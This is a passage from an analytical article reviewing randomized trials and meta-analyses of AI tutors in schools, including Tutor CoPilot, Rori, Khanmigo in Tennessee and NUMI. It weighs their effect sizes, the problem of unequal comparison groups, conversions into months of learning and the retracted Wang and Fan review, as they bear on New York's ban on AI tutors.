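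A more recent study found that AI taught math quickly and mostly accurately, but less effectively than one-to-one human tutors (Cambridge University Press & Assessment, *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts*, 1 December 2026). The AI tool had trouble giving students high-quality feedback (Tes, *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths*, 2026). In Eedi's trials, a supervisor could fix poor feedback before it reached the student, which may explain some of the difference in results.

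### AI that advises the tutor

Only the human tutor sees the AI in Tutor CoPilot. When a student makes a mistake in an online math session, the tutor can press a button to get three suggested replies, then send one, edit it, ask for others or ignore them all. *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of the tool from March to May 2024 with 783 tutors and 1,013 students in grades 3 to 6 in a large school district in the southern United States. The students were below grade level in math, and two thirds came from low-income families.

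Each session had a short quiz, called an exit ticket, that students had to pass before moving to the next lesson. They passed in 66 percent of sessions when their tutor had access to Tutor CoPilot and in 62 percent when the tutor didn't. Students of the lowest-rated tutors improved most, from 56 to 65 percent, which brought them level with students of better tutors. Tutor CoPilot cost about $20 per tutor per year.

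This is the cleanest comparison among the trials of AI in tutoring. Both groups of students had the same kind and length of session with a paid human tutor. The main difference was whether the tutor could press the button, though tutors with the button also had some training in how to use it. The 4-point gain is an intention-to-treat effect, and Wang and colleagues estimate that using the tool raised the pass rate by 14 points. Dividing 4 by 14 implies that tutors used it in roughly three sessions out of ten.

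Despite the gain on exit tickets, Wang and colleagues found no significant effect on the end-of-year standardized math test, which they had originally planned to use to judge the tool. But they had randomized tutors, not students, and the tutoring company matched students with whichever tutor was free. Most students therefore had some sessions with the tool and some without, over less than two months, so a difference was unlikely to show up in their test scores. The researchers roughly estimate that a full year with Tutor CoPilot might add 0.024 SD, which would move a median student from the 50th percentile to the 51st.

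Tutors with the tool were also about 10 percent more likely to ask students to explain their thinking, and they were less likely to offer generic praise. FutureEd reports the first figure as 10 percentage points, which would be a far larger change, since such requests made up only about 3 percent of tutors' messages. A 10 percent increase on that base is about one extra request per 300 messages. Either this small change matters a great deal or the suggestions helped in some other way.

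A ban on student-facing AI does not have to cover a tool like this. The supervised version of LearnLM is harder to classify because students read messages that an AI mostly wrote, but a teacher approved each one, much as a teacher might approve an AI-written worksheet.

### Extra lessons with AI

The largest effects come from Ghana and Nigeria, where the students with AI also got more teaching or practice than the students without it.

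Rori is a math tutor that students chat with on WhatsApp. It has more than 500 short lessons, works on basic phones with slow connections, and has a marginal cost of about $5 per student. Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues (2024), in *Effective and Scalable Math Support*, tested it in 11 schools run by Rising Academies, the school network that created it. Five schools, chosen at random, gave students a phone for two 30-minute sessions a week during study hall. In the other six, students had study hall without Rori. Students in grades 3 to 8 took the same 35-question math test in February and August 2023.

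The Rori group improved by 5.13 questions and the comparison group by 2.12. The difference of 3.01 questions is 0.36 SD, about twice the loss in the Turkish experiment. But the researchers describe the program as extra math instruction. At an hour a week for more than six months, Rori students had perhaps 25 more hours of math practice than the others, and any reasonable form of math practice for that long would probably have raised their scores.

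If an hour a week with a workbook would have produced a gain of 0.25 SD, for example, then Rori itself added 0.11 SD, and if the workbook would have produced 0.36 SD, Rori added nothing. To measure Rori's own contribution, the researchers would have needed a third group of schools that used study hall for math without Rori. They deliberately left this group out, reasoning that schools like these can't afford more teaching time or human tutors, so the realistic alternative to Rori is nothing extra.

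That reasoning makes sense for a school in Ghana deciding whether to introduce Rori, but not for an American district deciding whether to ban AI. When New York bans a tool in seventh grade, students spend the same minutes on something else, so the district needs to know how AI practice compares with other practice of the same length.

The Rori result is also less certain than it appears. Henkel and colleagues analyzed 477 students as if each had been randomly assigned individually, but the trial randomly assigned whole schools, of which there were only 11. With about 43 students per school, the standard correction multiplies the margin of error by √(1 + 42ρ), where ρ is the share of the variation in students' gains that lies between schools. If ρ were 0.1, the margin would more than double, and the effect would be barely distinguishable from zero.

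Students also dropped out unevenly. The Rori schools lost 100 of 336 students before the final test, and the other schools lost 60 of 301. Those who left had lower starting scores. This could distort a comparison of gains if the students who left would have gained less than those who stayed, although Henkel and colleagues argue that it can't. Larger trials may settle the matter. *AI, implementation and academic outcomes in poor resource settings* describes a pilot of Rori beyond its creator's own schools, and J-PAL's *Scaling AI-Powered Math Tutoring Across Diverse Educational Contexts* proposes a full-scale trial.

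The World Bank's trial in Nigeria has the same problem, because students in the program also got extra learning time. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone et al., 2025) evaluated a six-week after-school program in which first-year senior secondary students used Microsoft Copilot (GPT-4) to study English. On a test of English, AI and digital skills, students who were offered the program scored 0.31 SD higher than those who weren't. The program taught the AI and digital skills, which the comparison group had no particular reason to know. The effect on English alone was 0.23 SD.

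The comparison group had no after-school English lessons, so the 0.23 SD combines the effects of extra lessons, attention from a teacher and the chatbot. Burns (2026), in *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring*, quotes the World Bank team as saying that teachers played an essential role in monitoring and guiding how students used the AI. Copilot is an answer-giving chatbot, like the one that did harm in Turkey, so the Nigerian result suggests that close supervision by a teacher may prevent some of the harm. But the trial can't show whether those teachers would have achieved more or less without the chatbot.

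### Choosing the next problem

In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Chung, Zhang and colleagues tried to improve the choice of practice problems instead of the chat, because they suspected that students often don't know what to ask a chatbot. Their team includes Hamsa and Osbert Bastani, who led the Turkish experiment.

The trial ran from January to June 2025 as a Python course at ten high schools in Taipei. All students had the same recorded lectures, chatbot tutor and bank of practice problems. GPT-4o drafted most of the problems, and teaching assistants edited those drafts. Students had to solve each problem before moving on, and the platform blocked copying and pasting. Half the students, chosen at random, worked through the problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the other half, an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem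 from four levels.

To do this, the algorithm used students' edits and chat messages as well as whether their answers were right. A language model counted how many of each student's edits were serious attempts rather than layout changes. It also rated the student's chat, scoring questions about a concept higher than demands for the answer. The algorithm combined these signals into a running estimate of how much the student knew and how fast they were learning. It then simulated many possible sequences of problems, picked the one with the best predicted final performance, and assigned the first problem in that sequence.

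Students with personalized problems scored 0.15 SD higher on a final written exam taken without devices (margin of error about 0.02 to 0.28 SD). This result covers 770 students and excludes 154 seniors, for whom the algorithm started a month late in a shortened course. Including the seniors lowers the estimate to about 0.11 SD, which is not statistically significant.

Both groups in this trial had the AI tutor, so the 0.15 SD difference in scores shows only that one way of ordering the problems worked better than another. The trial did not compare students who had an AI tutor with students who did not. Chung and colleagues also randomly varied the chatbot's teaching style, for example by making it act like a fellow learner or a drill instructor, but this made no meaningful difference to exam scores.

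The two groups did about the same number of problems, but students with personalized problems spent much longer on them. The Hechinger Report puts the difference at about three minutes per problem, or an hour per module compared with half an hour or less. The researchers' analysis suggests that this extra effort accounts for almost all of the gain, though they caution that it can't prove cause and effect. The extra time is less of a flaw here than in Ghana because no school scheduled it. Students worked longer because the problems held their attention, so the extra time is part of the algorithm's effect. A school that limits practice to a fixed 20 minutes, as New York's math pilot does, might see little of this benefit.

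The students were also unusually motivated. They had volunteered for the course, which offered a certificate they could use in college applications.

### The Harvard physics trial

Advocates of AI tutoring in schools often cite *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025), a trial with undergraduates rather than schoolchildren. It taught 194 Harvard students two physics lessons, one with an AI tutor at home and the other in an ordinary class built around group problem-solving. Students gained about twice as much on a short quiz with the tutor, usually in less time than the class took. The tutor ran on GPT-4, and the team had spent months writing instructions that made it give hints one step at a time.

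Comparing the AI tutor with a well-taught class is a much tougher test than comparing it with no lesson. But the trial covered only one lesson of each kind, and students took the quiz immediately afterward, when even rereading tends to look effective. Harvard students taking physics have also had years of practice at studying alone, unlike a typical sixth grader. Burns nevertheless groups this trial with those in Nigeria, the UK and the southern United States, and finds "substantial learning gains across all studies".

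Other evidence from universities is less encouraging. In fall 2025, Jing Liu of the University of Maryland randomly assigned 15 of 30 professors there to add an AI assistant to their courses. Students in those courses became less engaged and got lower grades, according to *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026).

### The trials compared

| Trial | Students | Compared with | Length | Result | Equal time or teaching? |
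|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LearnLM on Eedi, UK | 165, ages 13–15 | Human tutor alone; prewritten hints | 7 weeks | 66% right on next topic, against 61% and 56% | Yes for human tutor, no for hints |
| Eedi's second trial, UK | 1,525, years 8–10 | Human tutor alone; videos and practice | 12 weeks | None published | Yes for human tutor, unclear for videos |
| Tutor CoPilot, US | 1,013, grades 3–6 | Same tutoring without AI advice | 7 weeks | 66% of exit tickets passed, against 62%; no clear gain on year-end test | Yes |
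| Rori, Ghana | 477, grades 3–8 | Study hall without Rori | February to August | 0.36 SD in math | No, an extra hour of math a week |
| Copilot, Nigeria | First year of senior secondary | No after-school program | 6 weeks | 0.23 SD in English | No, extra lessons with a teacher |
| Problem selection, Taipei | 770, high school | Same AI tutor, fixed order of problems | 5 months | 0.15 SD in Python | Same course, but students chose to spend longer |
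| Physics tutor, Harvard | 194 undergraduates | Class with group problem-solving | One lesson each way | About twice the gain on a quiz | Yes, or less time with AI |

The two school trials with the largest effects are also the two in which only the AI group got extra teaching or practice. Effects were smaller or less certain in trials with a more even comparison. None of these school trials compared practice with an unsupervised AI tutor to the same amount of practice without AI. The Turkish experiment did, and it found no gain from hints.

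### Converting standard deviations into months of school

Researchers and companies often translate effects into months of learning, which sound more impressive than fractions of an SD. Chung and colleagues describe their 0.15 SD as six to nine months of schooling "by some estimates", for an after-school course that lasted five months. The conversion is

months = 12 × effect in SD ÷ SD that students normally gain in a year.

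The conversion to months of schooling depends on how much students are assumed to learn in a year. Chung and colleagues used 0.20 to 0.30 SD a year, from World Bank estimates for high-performing school systems such as those of the United States and Finland. At those rates, the exam result of 0.15 SD equals half to three quarters of a year. The same World Bank work has a lower range of 0.15 to 0.21 SD, based on data pooled from several countries, which would make the result worth about nine to twelve months. A program can thus seem to add more months of learning only because students in ordinary schools learn less each year.

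Other researchers' conversions differ even more. The table shows what an effect of 0.15 SD would be worth at the rate each one used.

| Program | Claimed equivalent | 0.15 SD at the same rate |
|---|---|---|
| Eedi's platform without the AI tutor, UK | 0.30 SD = about 4 months | 2 months |
| Goblins, an AI math tutor, Arizona | 0.11 SD = about 3 months | 4 months |
| Rori, Ghana | 0.36 SD = about 1 year | 5 months |
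| Problem selection, Taipei | 0.15 SD = 6 to 9 months | 6 to 9 months |
| Copilot, Nigeria | 0.31 SD = 1.5 to 2 years | 9 to 12 months |

The same effect could therefore count as two months or a whole year. Some of this variation is legitimate, because students progress at different speeds in different countries, and young children's scores usually rise faster than teenagers'. But readers can't compare one program's months with another's. The three months reported for Goblins in Arizona, for example, represent an effect less than half the size of the one behind Eedi's four. The Goblins figure also isn't strictly an effect, because students weren't randomly assigned to use the program. As Barshay points out, those who used it more may have been keener on math.

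Another problem with the Taipei conversion is that the World Bank's figures describe how much general skills grow in a year at school, but the exam tested introductory Python, which most students learn nothing about in an ordinary year. Chung told The Hechinger Report that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate".

A trial's own comparison group is a better yardstick. In Ghana, students without Rori improved by 2.12 questions between February and August, and students with it improved by 3.01 more than that. The extra hour a week therefore added about 1.4 times the progress students normally made on this test over the same period. That supports the claim of roughly a year of learning, but only for basic numeracy and algebra, and an unknown part of the gain came from the extra practice time.

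Researchers can also avoid the conversion to months by comparing an effect with the effects of other education programs. Eedi cites a typical effect of about 0.10 SD, and Henkel and colleagues cite 0.20 SD as the threshold for a large effect. The Taipei result falls between the two. Even with these benchmarks, tests that researchers design for their own course tend to overstate its effect.

### What American schools can take from these trials

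All of these trials took steps to get students to use the tutor. Eedi's platform opened a chat automatically after a wrong answer, Rori had a place in the school timetable, and the Taipei students wanted their certificate. American schools have found this harder. Susanna Loeb, who runs a Stanford tutoring research center, said in *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says* that her field's biggest finding was that "the take-up is very low". She also said that no solid research showed AI tutoring could work at scale in the United States.

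*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) searched more than 800 papers available by October 2025 and found no high-quality causal study of AI's effects on students in American K-12 schools. Oreopoulos and Low's two-year trial of Khanmigo in Tennessee has since begun to fill that gap. No trial described here tested any of the five products in New York's high school pilots.

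British researchers are planning the comparisons that these trials lacked. J-PAL's *Bridging the Gap* describes a trial of Eedi that will use a standardized math test with about 5,900 students in the 2026–27 school year. The Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF launches three landmark studies* announces three trials, one of which may be the most useful for judging a ban. In that trial, students aged 14 and 15 in up to 63 English schools will revise science with an ordinary chatbot, with the same chatbot in a guided mode, or without AI, then take a test without AI one to two weeks later. The foundation plans to run its trials in the spring and summer of 2027, so the results will probably come too late for New York's advisory coalition, which reports in April.

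## Long trials in ordinary schools

Oreopoulos and Low followed students in 18 middle schools for two school years, from 2024 to 2026, to see what happens when an AI tutor becomes part of the ordinary school day. They believe theirs is the largest and longest experiment on AI tutoring in public schools. The schools are in Hamilton County, Tennessee, which includes Chattanooga. The students were in grades 6 to 8, and New York's ban covers all three grades.

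### The Khanmigo trial

Khan Academy is a nonprofit that provides online lessons and practice exercises, mostly in math. In 2023 it launched Khanmigo, a guided tutor that students can open in a chat window beside an exercise.

Hamilton County gives students who are behind in math an extra session of 25 to 40 minutes every day, with a specialist or classroom teacher leading a group of about four to eight students. In each school, Oreopoulos and Low randomly chose one or two grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo. In total, 28 grades were assigned to the program and 25 were not. Khan Academy set each student's exercises based on their latest score on MAP, a standardized test the district gives three times a year.

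The other grades continued with their usual remedial math. In 14 of the 18 schools this included practice software without an AI tutor, such as IXL, Zearn or Waggle, and in the other four it meant small-group teaching and worksheets. Both groups attended about 94 percent of their sessions, so the program changed what students did in that time without adding to it. The trials in Ghana and Nigeria lacked this kind of even comparison.

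Being in a grade assigned to the program raised students' MAP scores by 1.3 national percentile ranks per term. Over a school year the effect was about 0.06 SD, with a plausible range from roughly zero to 0.13. The effect was 0.02 SD in the first year and 0.08 in the second. That difference could be due to chance, but students also practiced more in the second year. Even then, those attending the sessions practiced for about 45 minutes a week, although their timetable included at least two hours. Schools canceled or shortened sessions for tests, assemblies, field trips and staff absences.

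The researchers estimate that taking part for all of the second year had a larger effect, 0.14 SD. Students left the remedial sessions once they had caught up, but Oreopoulos and Low kept them in the analysis because dropping them would have removed many of the students who had improved most. On average, students assigned to the program spent about 61 percent of their terms that year in the sessions. Dividing the second-year effect of 0.084 SD by 0.61 gives about 0.14. This calculation assumes that students got no further benefit from the program after they left. If they did, 0.14 is too high.

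Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, prefers the 0.14 figure. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, he reasonably argues that even a modest gain is impressive when most of the comparison classes were using rival software. But he also says the 0.14 comes from looking only at students who stayed for the whole second year, which the researchers deliberately avoided doing. A district deciding whether to buy the program should expect a gain closer to 0.06 or 0.08, since its students will also leave remedial sessions when they catch up.

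Because MAP scores determined which exercises students got, the program may have prepared them for that test in particular. To check this, Oreopoulos and Low plan to add results from Tennessee's state exam, which has no such connection to Khan Academy, once those results are final.

### Why the gains probably came from practice

No group in the trial used Khan Academy without Khanmigo, so the researchers needed an outside estimate of what practice alone would have done. Eames, Brunskill and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-assisted learning in the real world*, analyzed three years of records for more than 200,000 students in districts that used Khan Academy. They looked at how scores changed when the same teacher's classes practiced more in one year than in another. A class that practiced for 6.6 hours over the year gained 0.031 SD compared with no practice, or about 0.0047 SD per hour.

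Nobody assigned those classes to practice more, so the teachers might have been teaching better in the years when they used Khan Academy most. Bogdan Yamkovenko, who heads effectiveness research at Khan Academy and co-wrote the study, answers this objection in *Isolating the Impact of EdTech in Real-World Classrooms*. The team found no link between changes in math practice and changes in reading scores, which makes a general improvement in teaching less likely.

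In the second year of the Tennessee trial, students assigned to the program practiced for an average of 10.8 hours. At 0.0047 SD per hour, practice alone would have raised their scores by about 0.05 SD. Eames and colleagues found gains of 0.0086 SD per hour in classes that were especially efficient at turning practice into mastered skills. At that rate, 10.8 hours would have raised scores by about 0.09 SD. The actual effect, 0.08 SD, falls between the two estimates. Oreopoulos and Low therefore conclude that the test scores can be explained without the AI tutor.

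These results don't rule out a benefit from Khanmigo. The trial's estimate of the gain per hour is about 0.007 SD, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 0.015. Barshay (2026), in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*, writes that the tutor "didn't add anything", but the researchers say only that their design can't isolate its contribution.

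Oreopoulos and Low also compared students within the program. Students scored about 0.015 SD higher for each additional skill they mastered per week. Those who chatted more with Khanmigo also scored slightly higher, but this link disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the number of skills mastered. If chatting helped students master skills, that adjustment would hide the benefit, which makes the result weaker evidence against the tutor. A better reason to doubt that Khanmigo had much effect is that students rarely used it.

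### What students wrote to the tutor

For the second year, Oreopoulos and Low matched 563 students' messages to records of their exercises. Of these students, 96 percent wrote to Khanmigo at least once, but the median student sent no messages on two thirds of the days they practiced. The researchers also divided practice into sessions, each running from the start of one exercise to the start of the next. The median student messaged Khanmigo in only 17 percent of the sessions in which they made a mistake, when a tutor should be most useful.

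Students sent about 94,000 messages during exercises, which the researchers sorted into five kinds.

| Kind of message | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer to a question from Khanmigo, without explanation | 39.4% | The lengths of two sides |
| Click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% | A button asking for help checking an answer |
| Mathematical question or step of reasoning | 14.5% | Asking what "perpendicular" means |
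| Minimal reply or request for the answer | 12.6% | "idk" |
| Off-task | 9.3% | A request for an essay on the history of pizza |

The short answers may mean that students were putting in little effort, but Khanmigo's questions are short, so even a cooperative student would often reply with a number. Students put mathematics into words in only about one message in seven.

This adds up to little tutoring. Suppose, for example, that a student makes at least one mistake in 60 exercise sessions over the school year.

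1. At the median rate of 17 percent, the student writes to Khanmigo in about 10 of those sessions and works through the other 50 without it.
2. Conversations in such sessions had a median of three student messages, so the student sends about 30 messages.
3. If 14.5 percent of them contain a question or a step of reasoning, that makes about four.

Four messages over a 36-week school year is one every nine weeks. Some students wrote much more. At the mean of 6.5 messages per conversation, rather than the median, the student would send about 65 messages, about nine of them with some reasoning. That is still very little compared with an hour of talking with a human tutor.

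For most of the trial, students had to click an icon to start a chat with Khanmigo. On 29 January 2026, Khan Academy changed the exercise page so that the chat opened automatically shortly after the page loaded. Oreopoulos and Low detected no change in how often students wrote to Khanmigo or in how much they wrote once they had started. This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else could have masked a small effect, but the need to click is unlikely to explain the low use.

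Barshay thinks many students tried to get answers from Khanmigo and largely stopped using it when it refused. The messages are consistent with this, but they don't show why anyone stopped. Oreopoulos and Low emphasize a more general reluctance to seek help, since asking about a mistake takes effort now and any benefit comes later. Khan has compared Khanmigo to a teacher who sits at the back of the room and waits for students to come for help. "Some will; most won't," he told Chalkbeat in an interview carried by the Miami Herald as *Khan Academy's founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*.

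### Younger children and an AI reading program

Use was even lower in two trials with elementary school students. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports on both trials, which gave 355 children in two districts access to an AI program for learning to read. In one district, 174 children in grades 1 to 5 had access to it at after-school sites. In the other, 181 children in grades 1 to 3 used it during the school day. The children were supposed to have at least two 30-minute sessions a week for 14 to 31 weeks.

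All the children in these trials had the AI program. The researchers randomly assigned some to work on it alone and others to work in small groups with a human helper, who encouraged them and fixed technical problems but didn't teach reading. The helpers were program staff in the first district and middle school students in the second.

| | After-school district | School-day district |
|---|---|---|
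| Children without a helper who ever used the program | 61% | 53% |
| Average use without a helper | 2.2 minutes a week | 5.2 minutes a week |
| Extra use with a helper | 1.0 minute a week | 4.4 minutes a week |
| Stories read per week, without and with a helper | 0.28 and 0.48 | 1.14 and 2.05 |
| Effect of the helper on reading scores | None detected | None detected |

The averages in the second row include children who never logged in. Among those who used the program at least once, the average comes to about 4 minutes a week in the first district and 10 in the second. The company that makes the program says students usually start to benefit at 30 minutes a week.

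The helpers increased use of the program even though they spent about half of each session on conversation. But the increase over the whole trial was only about 22 minutes in the after-school district and 98 minutes in the other, which is too little extra practice to expect a change in reading scores. And because every child had access to the program, the trials couldn't test whether it teaches reading.

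Children this young seldom decide whether to open a laptop in class, so the low figures probably reflect how adults ran the sessions as much as what the children wanted. Use varied a lot from place to place, and at one school even children without a helper averaged 18 minutes a week.

Companies that sell AI reading tutors maintain that their products work. Mark Angel, the chief executive of Amira, said that independent teams had repeatedly found that Amira helps, according to *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says*. That may be true of children who use such a program as intended. In Las Cruces, New Mexico, where parents objected to Amira recording their children's voices, the school district decided this summer to stop using the tutoring program.

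### A tutor that opens after a mistake

An experiment in the same Tennessee district compared practice software with an AI tutor to the same software without one, which the Khanmigo trial couldn't do. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) built a math program called NUMI for *Making AI Tutoring Productive* and tested it with more than 6,000 students in grades 6 to 8 at 20 schools. Each student used NUMI for a single class period of about 50 minutes in March 2026 and took a short test a week later.

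The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of two versions. In the version without AI, a student who made a mistake saw a worked solution. In the version with AI, a student's first mistake started a step-by-step walkthrough with questions along the way, and later mistakes led to either a walkthrough or a worked solution. Separately, the researchers required half the students in each group to get three questions in a row right before moving on. This rule was meant to give students more reason to learn from the tutor, since they would soon have to solve a similar problem alone.

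After a mistake, students under the three-in-a-row rule were 8.5 percentage points more likely to get the next question right if they had the AI tutor, and they needed about one fewer attempt to reach a correct answer. They also took nearly three minutes longer to reach one, so they got through fewer questions in the period.

A week later, 40.2 percent of these students correctly answered the test question closest to what they had practiced first, compared with 37.0 percent of those without AI. If the tutor had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in 15. The researchers made several comparisons, and this was among the most favorable. AI made no clear difference for students who could move on at any time. The result is best treated as a hint, and Philip Oreopoulos describes it similarly in FutureEd's *Students Slow Down, Learn More With an AI Tutor*. But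 the possible gain is not trivial for one class period, since practicing with the software at all raised scores on that type of question by only about 4 points.

Mayor Mamdani said he had yet to see a study without industry funding in which AI benefited younger students. The NUMI experiment, funded by a private foundation, two Canadian research councils and the research center J-PAL, comes close, but the gain is too uncertain to prove him wrong.

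Without AI, the three-in-a-row rule raised the share of students who got three answers in a row right by 29 percentage points, but it did not improve their scores a week later. Some students may have guessed their way through, or learned the pattern of the questions and soon forgotten it. The number of skills a company reports that students have "mastered" on its platform may therefore be a poor measure of what they have learned.

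### Older software, human tutors and what they cost

Oreopoulos and Low summarize two decades of experiments on computer-assisted learning in math, most of which found gains of 0.05 to 0.20 SD. The Khanmigo program's effect of 0.06 SD is within that range, but near the bottom, though many of the comparison students were also using this kind of software.

Low use was a problem for that software too. Stanford University's *Even small amounts of online math practice can improve skills* (2026) reports that students in the Khan Academy records averaged about six hours of practice in a year. Critics call low use the "5 Percent Problem" because companies' most impressive results often come from the roughly 5 percent of students who practice as much as the company recommends. Those students tend to be more motivated to begin with.

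Schools can get students to practice much more by putting someone in charge of practice. Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal studied 83 government boarding schools in Uttar Pradesh, India, all of which had access to Khan Academy (*How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, 2026). In schools chosen at random, a full-time supervisor kept the internet working, protected practice time and monitored students' progress. Practice rose from 7 to 47 minutes a week, and math scores rose by almost half a standard deviation over 31 weeks.

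The extra practice comes to about 21 hours. That makes the gain per hour roughly three times what it was in Tennessee, so more practice can't be the whole explanation. The supervisors also coordinated the exercises with teachers, and software tends to help most where the teaching it replaces is weak. An American district that hired similar supervisors would probably see a smaller gain.

Human tutoring has a better record than software. It raises scores by about 0.3 standard deviations on average in randomized trials, according to Oreopoulos and Low. An earlier version of one review, covering 96 trials, put the average at 0.37. But frequent tutoring often costs several thousand dollars per student per year, and districts struggle to find enough tutors. Khan Academy with Khanmigo cost Hamilton County about $15 per student.

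If tutoring costs $3,000 per student and raises scores by 0.3 SD, each 0.1 SD costs $1,000. The Khanmigo program cost $15 per student for 0.06 SD, or $25 per 0.1 SD. That figure understates the software's full cost, because Hamilton County was already paying for the teachers, rooms and laptops. A district also wouldn't necessarily match a good tutor by buying more licenses, since students have limited time to practice.

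At these prices, a ban wouldn't save enough to pay for many staff, though some parents argue for one so that schools can spend the money on people instead. A middle school with 600 students would save $9,000 a year by dropping a license that costs $15 per student, enough to give three of them a $3,000 tutor.

### What a ban would take away

In classrooms like those in Hamilton County, switching off the AI tutor would have very little effect on students' scores. Even if Khanmigo had produced a quarter of the second-year gain, removing it would lower scores by about 0.02 SD, or less than one percentile point for a mid-range student. Most of the benefit seems to come from regular practice on exercises at the right level, which doesn't require generative AI. Barshay reports that schools can now turn Khanmigo off completely and keep the rest of Khan Academy.

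A ban could do more harm if it removed the practice as well. New York has said it will drop any product whose AI features it can't disconnect. If a middle school lost a program as effective as Hamilton County's and went back to the mix of worksheets and older software that the comparison classes used, its remedial students would gain perhaps 0.06 to 0.08 SD less a year. Whether a vendor lets schools turn off the AI features may therefore matter more for learning than the ban itself.

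Students' low use of the tutors limits both what they would lose under a ban and what can be concluded from the trials about AI tutors in general. A tutor that students wrote to after most of their mistakes might do considerably better. The NUMI experiment gives some reason to think so, though it lasted only one class period. Such a tutor might also do worse. In Jing Liu's university trial, final grades fell by 0.37 SD among sections of the same course, according to the abstract quoted by Bartanen (2026) in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*. The researchers suspect that the tutor replaced work students would otherwise have done. Undergraduates manage their own study time, so middle schoolers in a supervised session might not react the same way.

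A district also can't infer much about ordinary chatbots from students' lack of interest in Khanmigo. Students who ignore a tutor that withholds answers may readily use a chatbot that supplies them, as students did in the Turkish experiment.

Khan Academy has since redesigned the tutor. A student who asks for help before trying a problem now gets little more than a hint and some encouragement, but after a wrong answer Khanmigo automatically starts working through the problem with the student. Khan told Barshay he also plans to count problems redone with Khanmigo's help toward the correct answers a student needs. He says all of Khan Academy's partner districts will use the new version this school year, so schools are now deciding about a tutor that works more like NUMI than like the one students in Hamilton County ignored.

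## What pooled reviews show, and who paid for the studies

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one average effect. Most meta-analyses of generative AI report average gains far larger than those in the long school trials. Tang, Wang and colleagues pooled 52 studies in *Transforming Learning or Empty Promise?* and found an average gain of 1.19 SD, enough to move a median student to the 88th percentile. That is about four times the average effect of human tutoring and twenty times the yearly gain from the Khanmigo program in Tennessee.

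### How far the averages differ

Other reviews found smaller effects. *Evaluating the effects of Generative AI on student learning outcomes* (Hu, Pang and Xing, 2025) pooled 21 studies. *Evidence of Impact and Interpretational Limits of Generative AI in STEM education* (Boolzen and colleagues) pooled 33 studies in science, technology, engineering and math. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) covers ten studies of people learning to program. Two 2025 reviews, by Deng and colleagues and by Wang and Fan, shaped much of the early debate about ChatGPT.

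*LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues, 2026) is a meta-analysis of generative AI in math, updated every two months. The November version covers 37 studies with 6,061 participants. Children of school age or younger took part in 23 of the studies.

| Review | Studies pooled | Average effect | Later correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 52 | 1.19 SD | None found |
| Wang and Fan | 51 | 0.87 SD | Retracted in April 2026 |
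| Boolzen and colleagues | 33 | 0.74 SD | 0.08 SD after adjusting for publication bias |
| Deng and colleagues | 62 | 0.70 SD | Disputed, not retracted |
| Hu and colleagues | 21 | 0.57 SD | None found |
| Strohmaier and colleagues | 37 | 0.52 SD | Revised every two months |
| Programming review | 10 | 0.14 SD, not distinguishable from zero | None found |

A review limited to schools, *How Does AI-Assisted Teaching Influence K–12 Student Learning?*, pooled 26 studies and found a large effect. But it covers AI-assisted teaching in general, and its overall result combines academic performance with students' feelings about learning.

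### The retracted review

Wang and Fan recommended "broad use of ChatGPT at various grade levels". Six days after their paper came out, František Bartoš and colleagues published a reanalysis of the same data that found substantial publication bias, the tendency for studies with favorable results to be published more often than others. *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025) About ChatGPT* alleged numerous mistakes in the data Wang and Fan took from the original studies. The journal retracted Wang and Fan's paper on 22 April 2026, almost a year after publication, citing discrepancies that undermined confidence in the analysis. By then, hundreds of research papers had cited it, Ben Williamson of the University of Edinburgh wrote in an essay for NEPC, *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*.

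The review by Deng and colleagues is only a weak check on Wang and Fan's, because it includes 31 of their 51 studies. In *Color Me Confounded*, Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026) went back to the original studies behind both reviews. They had to discard four of the 20 studies that only Wang and Fan had used. One duplicated another study on the list, one had been retracted, one did not compare an experimental group with a control group, and one was itself a meta-analysis.

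Lawson and colleagues found that many of the usable studies also gave the ChatGPT group something else, such as extra feedback or practice. The Rori trial in Ghana had the same problem. Where studies reported that ChatGPT improved learning, the comparison often had a flaw like this, or the paper left out the details needed to check for one. In an earlier paper, *ChatGPT in Education*, Weidlich and colleagues audited some of Deng's studies and similarly found that only a small minority clearly described both groups and used a valid measure of learning.

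Strohmaier and colleagues report that Patrick O'Neill examined 14 peer-reviewed meta-analyses of AI in education and found serious faults in every one.

### How an average can mislead

Suppose that researchers run ten equally large studies of the same chatbot, with these results.

| Type of study | Effects found (SD) | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Two let students use the chatbot during the test | 1.0, 1.0 | Both |
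| Three test students without AI right after one lesson | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | All three |
| Five test students without AI after a full term | 0.2, 0.1, 0, 0, −0.05 | Only the 0.2 |

A meta-analysis of the six published studies gives an average effect of 0.57 SD. But a school wants to know what students can do without AI after a term, so the two studies that allowed the chatbot in the test should be removed, which lowers the average to 0.35. Removing the one-lesson studies as well leaves a single result of 0.2, and adding the four unpublished results lowers the average to 0.05. The original average was therefore more than ten times too high for the school's purpose, even though every result in it was correct.

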